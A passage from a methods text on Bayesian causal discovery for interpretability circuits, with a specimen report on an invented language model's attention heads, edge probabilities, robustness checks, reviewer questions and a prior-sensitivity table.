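Lee, Wong and Ni (2026), in *cyclinbayes*, a software package for Bayesian causal discovery, offer a central graph as an alternative. Their method computes, for each graph G sampled from the posterior, its expected distance from the others:

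D(G) = Σ P(G′ | data) × distance(G, G′).

The method selects the sampled graph with the smallest expected distance. The distance can be the number of edges that differ or how often the graphs disagree about the effects of interventions. In the two-route example, the graphs differ by four edges, so each has an expected distance of 2. The empty graph also has an expected distance of 2, but the method can't select it because it isn't in the sample.

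A 90% set is the most informative summary when it is small. With 20 independent edges, each with probability 0.5, it would contain over 940,000 graphs. A report on a larger problem should therefore give the probabilities of the claims that matter, computed from whole graphs, along with the edge probabilities. *cyclinbayes* computes these probabilities for claims that a particular group of edges is present. For a claim such as "some route connects A to C", the analyst has to check each sampled graph for any such route.

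### A specimen report

This report is about an invented eight-layer model that completes sentences with names. All the numbers in the report are invented, but the probabilities follow from the estimates and the prior.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How does a signal about repeated names get from head A to head C? |
| Scope | Average effects in one set of weights, for prompts from one generator |
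| Variables | Heads A, B, D and C, in that layer order. Each value is the head's output along the direction that best separates prompts with and without a repeated name, scaled to a standard deviation of 1 |
| Meaning of an edge | Raising the source by 1 changes the target by more than 0.05 in either direction, with the other listed heads fixed |
| Prior on graphs | A probability of 0.25 for each of the six possible edges, independently |
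| Prior on strengths | Without an edge, uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. With an edge, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, excluding that range |
| Data | 2,000 prompts from 200 templates |
| Interventions | Whole-head patches with values from unrelated prompts, chosen separately for each head: A alone to find B's parents, A and B to find D's, and A, B and D to find C's |

The estimated strengths all have a standard error of 0.02.

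| Edge | Estimated strength | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.45 | over 0.999 |
| B → C | 0.40 | over 0.999 |
| A → D | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| D → C | 0.083 | 0.35 |
| A → C | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B → D | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

The most probable graph, with edges A → B, B → C and A → D, has a probability of 0.61. The same graph with D → C added is second, at 0.34. Together they account for 95% of the probability.

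**Claims.** The probability that A influences C through B is over 0.99. The probability that A also influences C through D is 0.34.

**Checks.**

| Assumption or risk | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common causes | Patch the source of every edge with unrelated values | The patches break any such link |
| Nonlinear effects | Measure the interaction between B and D in their effect on C | 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02 |
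| Unnatural activations | Keep later neurons within their usual ranges | Effects shrink by 4% |
| Poor predictions | Predict pairs of patches on 50 new templates | 90% intervals contain 88% of results |
| Poor calibration | Run the pipeline on 40 planted networks | Of edges given 0.2 to 0.5 (mean 0.34), 39% are real |
| Structure not due to training | Compare A's total effect on C in 20 random networks | 0.22 in the trained model, at most 0.06 in the others (p = 0.048) |

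The conclusion about D depends on the prior and on what an edge means. If each edge had a prior probability of 0.5, the leading graph would include D → C. Any edge could also represent an effect that passes through heads or MLP layers the graph leaves out, so adding components could replace a direct edge with an indirect route. A different prompt generator could change all the strengths.

Multiplying edge probabilities is safe here, unlike in the two-route example, because the analyst chose the patched values separately for each head. Evidence about one edge therefore gives almost no information about another. The probability of the route through D is 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.33.

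The report states the prior on strengths because it affects the edge probabilities, as in the earlier single-edge calculation. *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (Dombowsky and Dunson, 2025) shows a similar sensitivity for variables with a few possible values. If a variable is on in all three cases where its parent has a certain value, a prior worth one imaginary case each of "on" and "off" puts the probability of "on" for that parent value at 0.8, while a prior worth 100 of each puts it at about 0.51.

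### Questions for a reviewer

- How large does an effect have to be to count as an edge, and on which prompts?
- Which components did the analyst leave out, and could any of them influence several of the others?
- Did the analyst choose the components or the prior using the same data?
- Do the probabilities come from a posterior, from repeated analyses or from a trained scorer?
- Which interventions could have shown that the leading graph was wrong, and did the analyst run them?
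- How well did the method do on planted circuits with redundancy and cancellation?
- Do the main claims hold under another reasonable prior or cutoff?
- Did the analyst compute claims about routes from whole graphs?

### When a simpler report is better

Reporting a single graph is enough when that graph has nearly all the probability under every reasonable prior and has passed tests on new interventions. In the specimen, the route through B meets this standard. Exploratory work that only proposes a hypothesis can also report a single graph, as long as the paper says that it is exploratory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its own framework.

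A sensitivity table is better when the answer depends mainly on choices that the data can't settle. The edge D → C is an example:

| Prior probability of the edge | Cutoff of 0.02 | Cutoff of 0.05 | Cutoff of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The 0.35 in the specimen is correct for its stated prior and cutoff, but a reader who saw only that number would learn little about D. The measurement is quite precise, with a strength of 0.083 and a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.12. For a single edge like this, the analyst should report the strength and its interval and let readers decide whether an effect of that size matters.

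A table is also the better choice when the analyst has no credible likelihood, for instance because the linear model fails on new interventions and there is no replacement. The table can show how the circuit changes with the ablation, metric and prompts without assigning probabilities to graphs.
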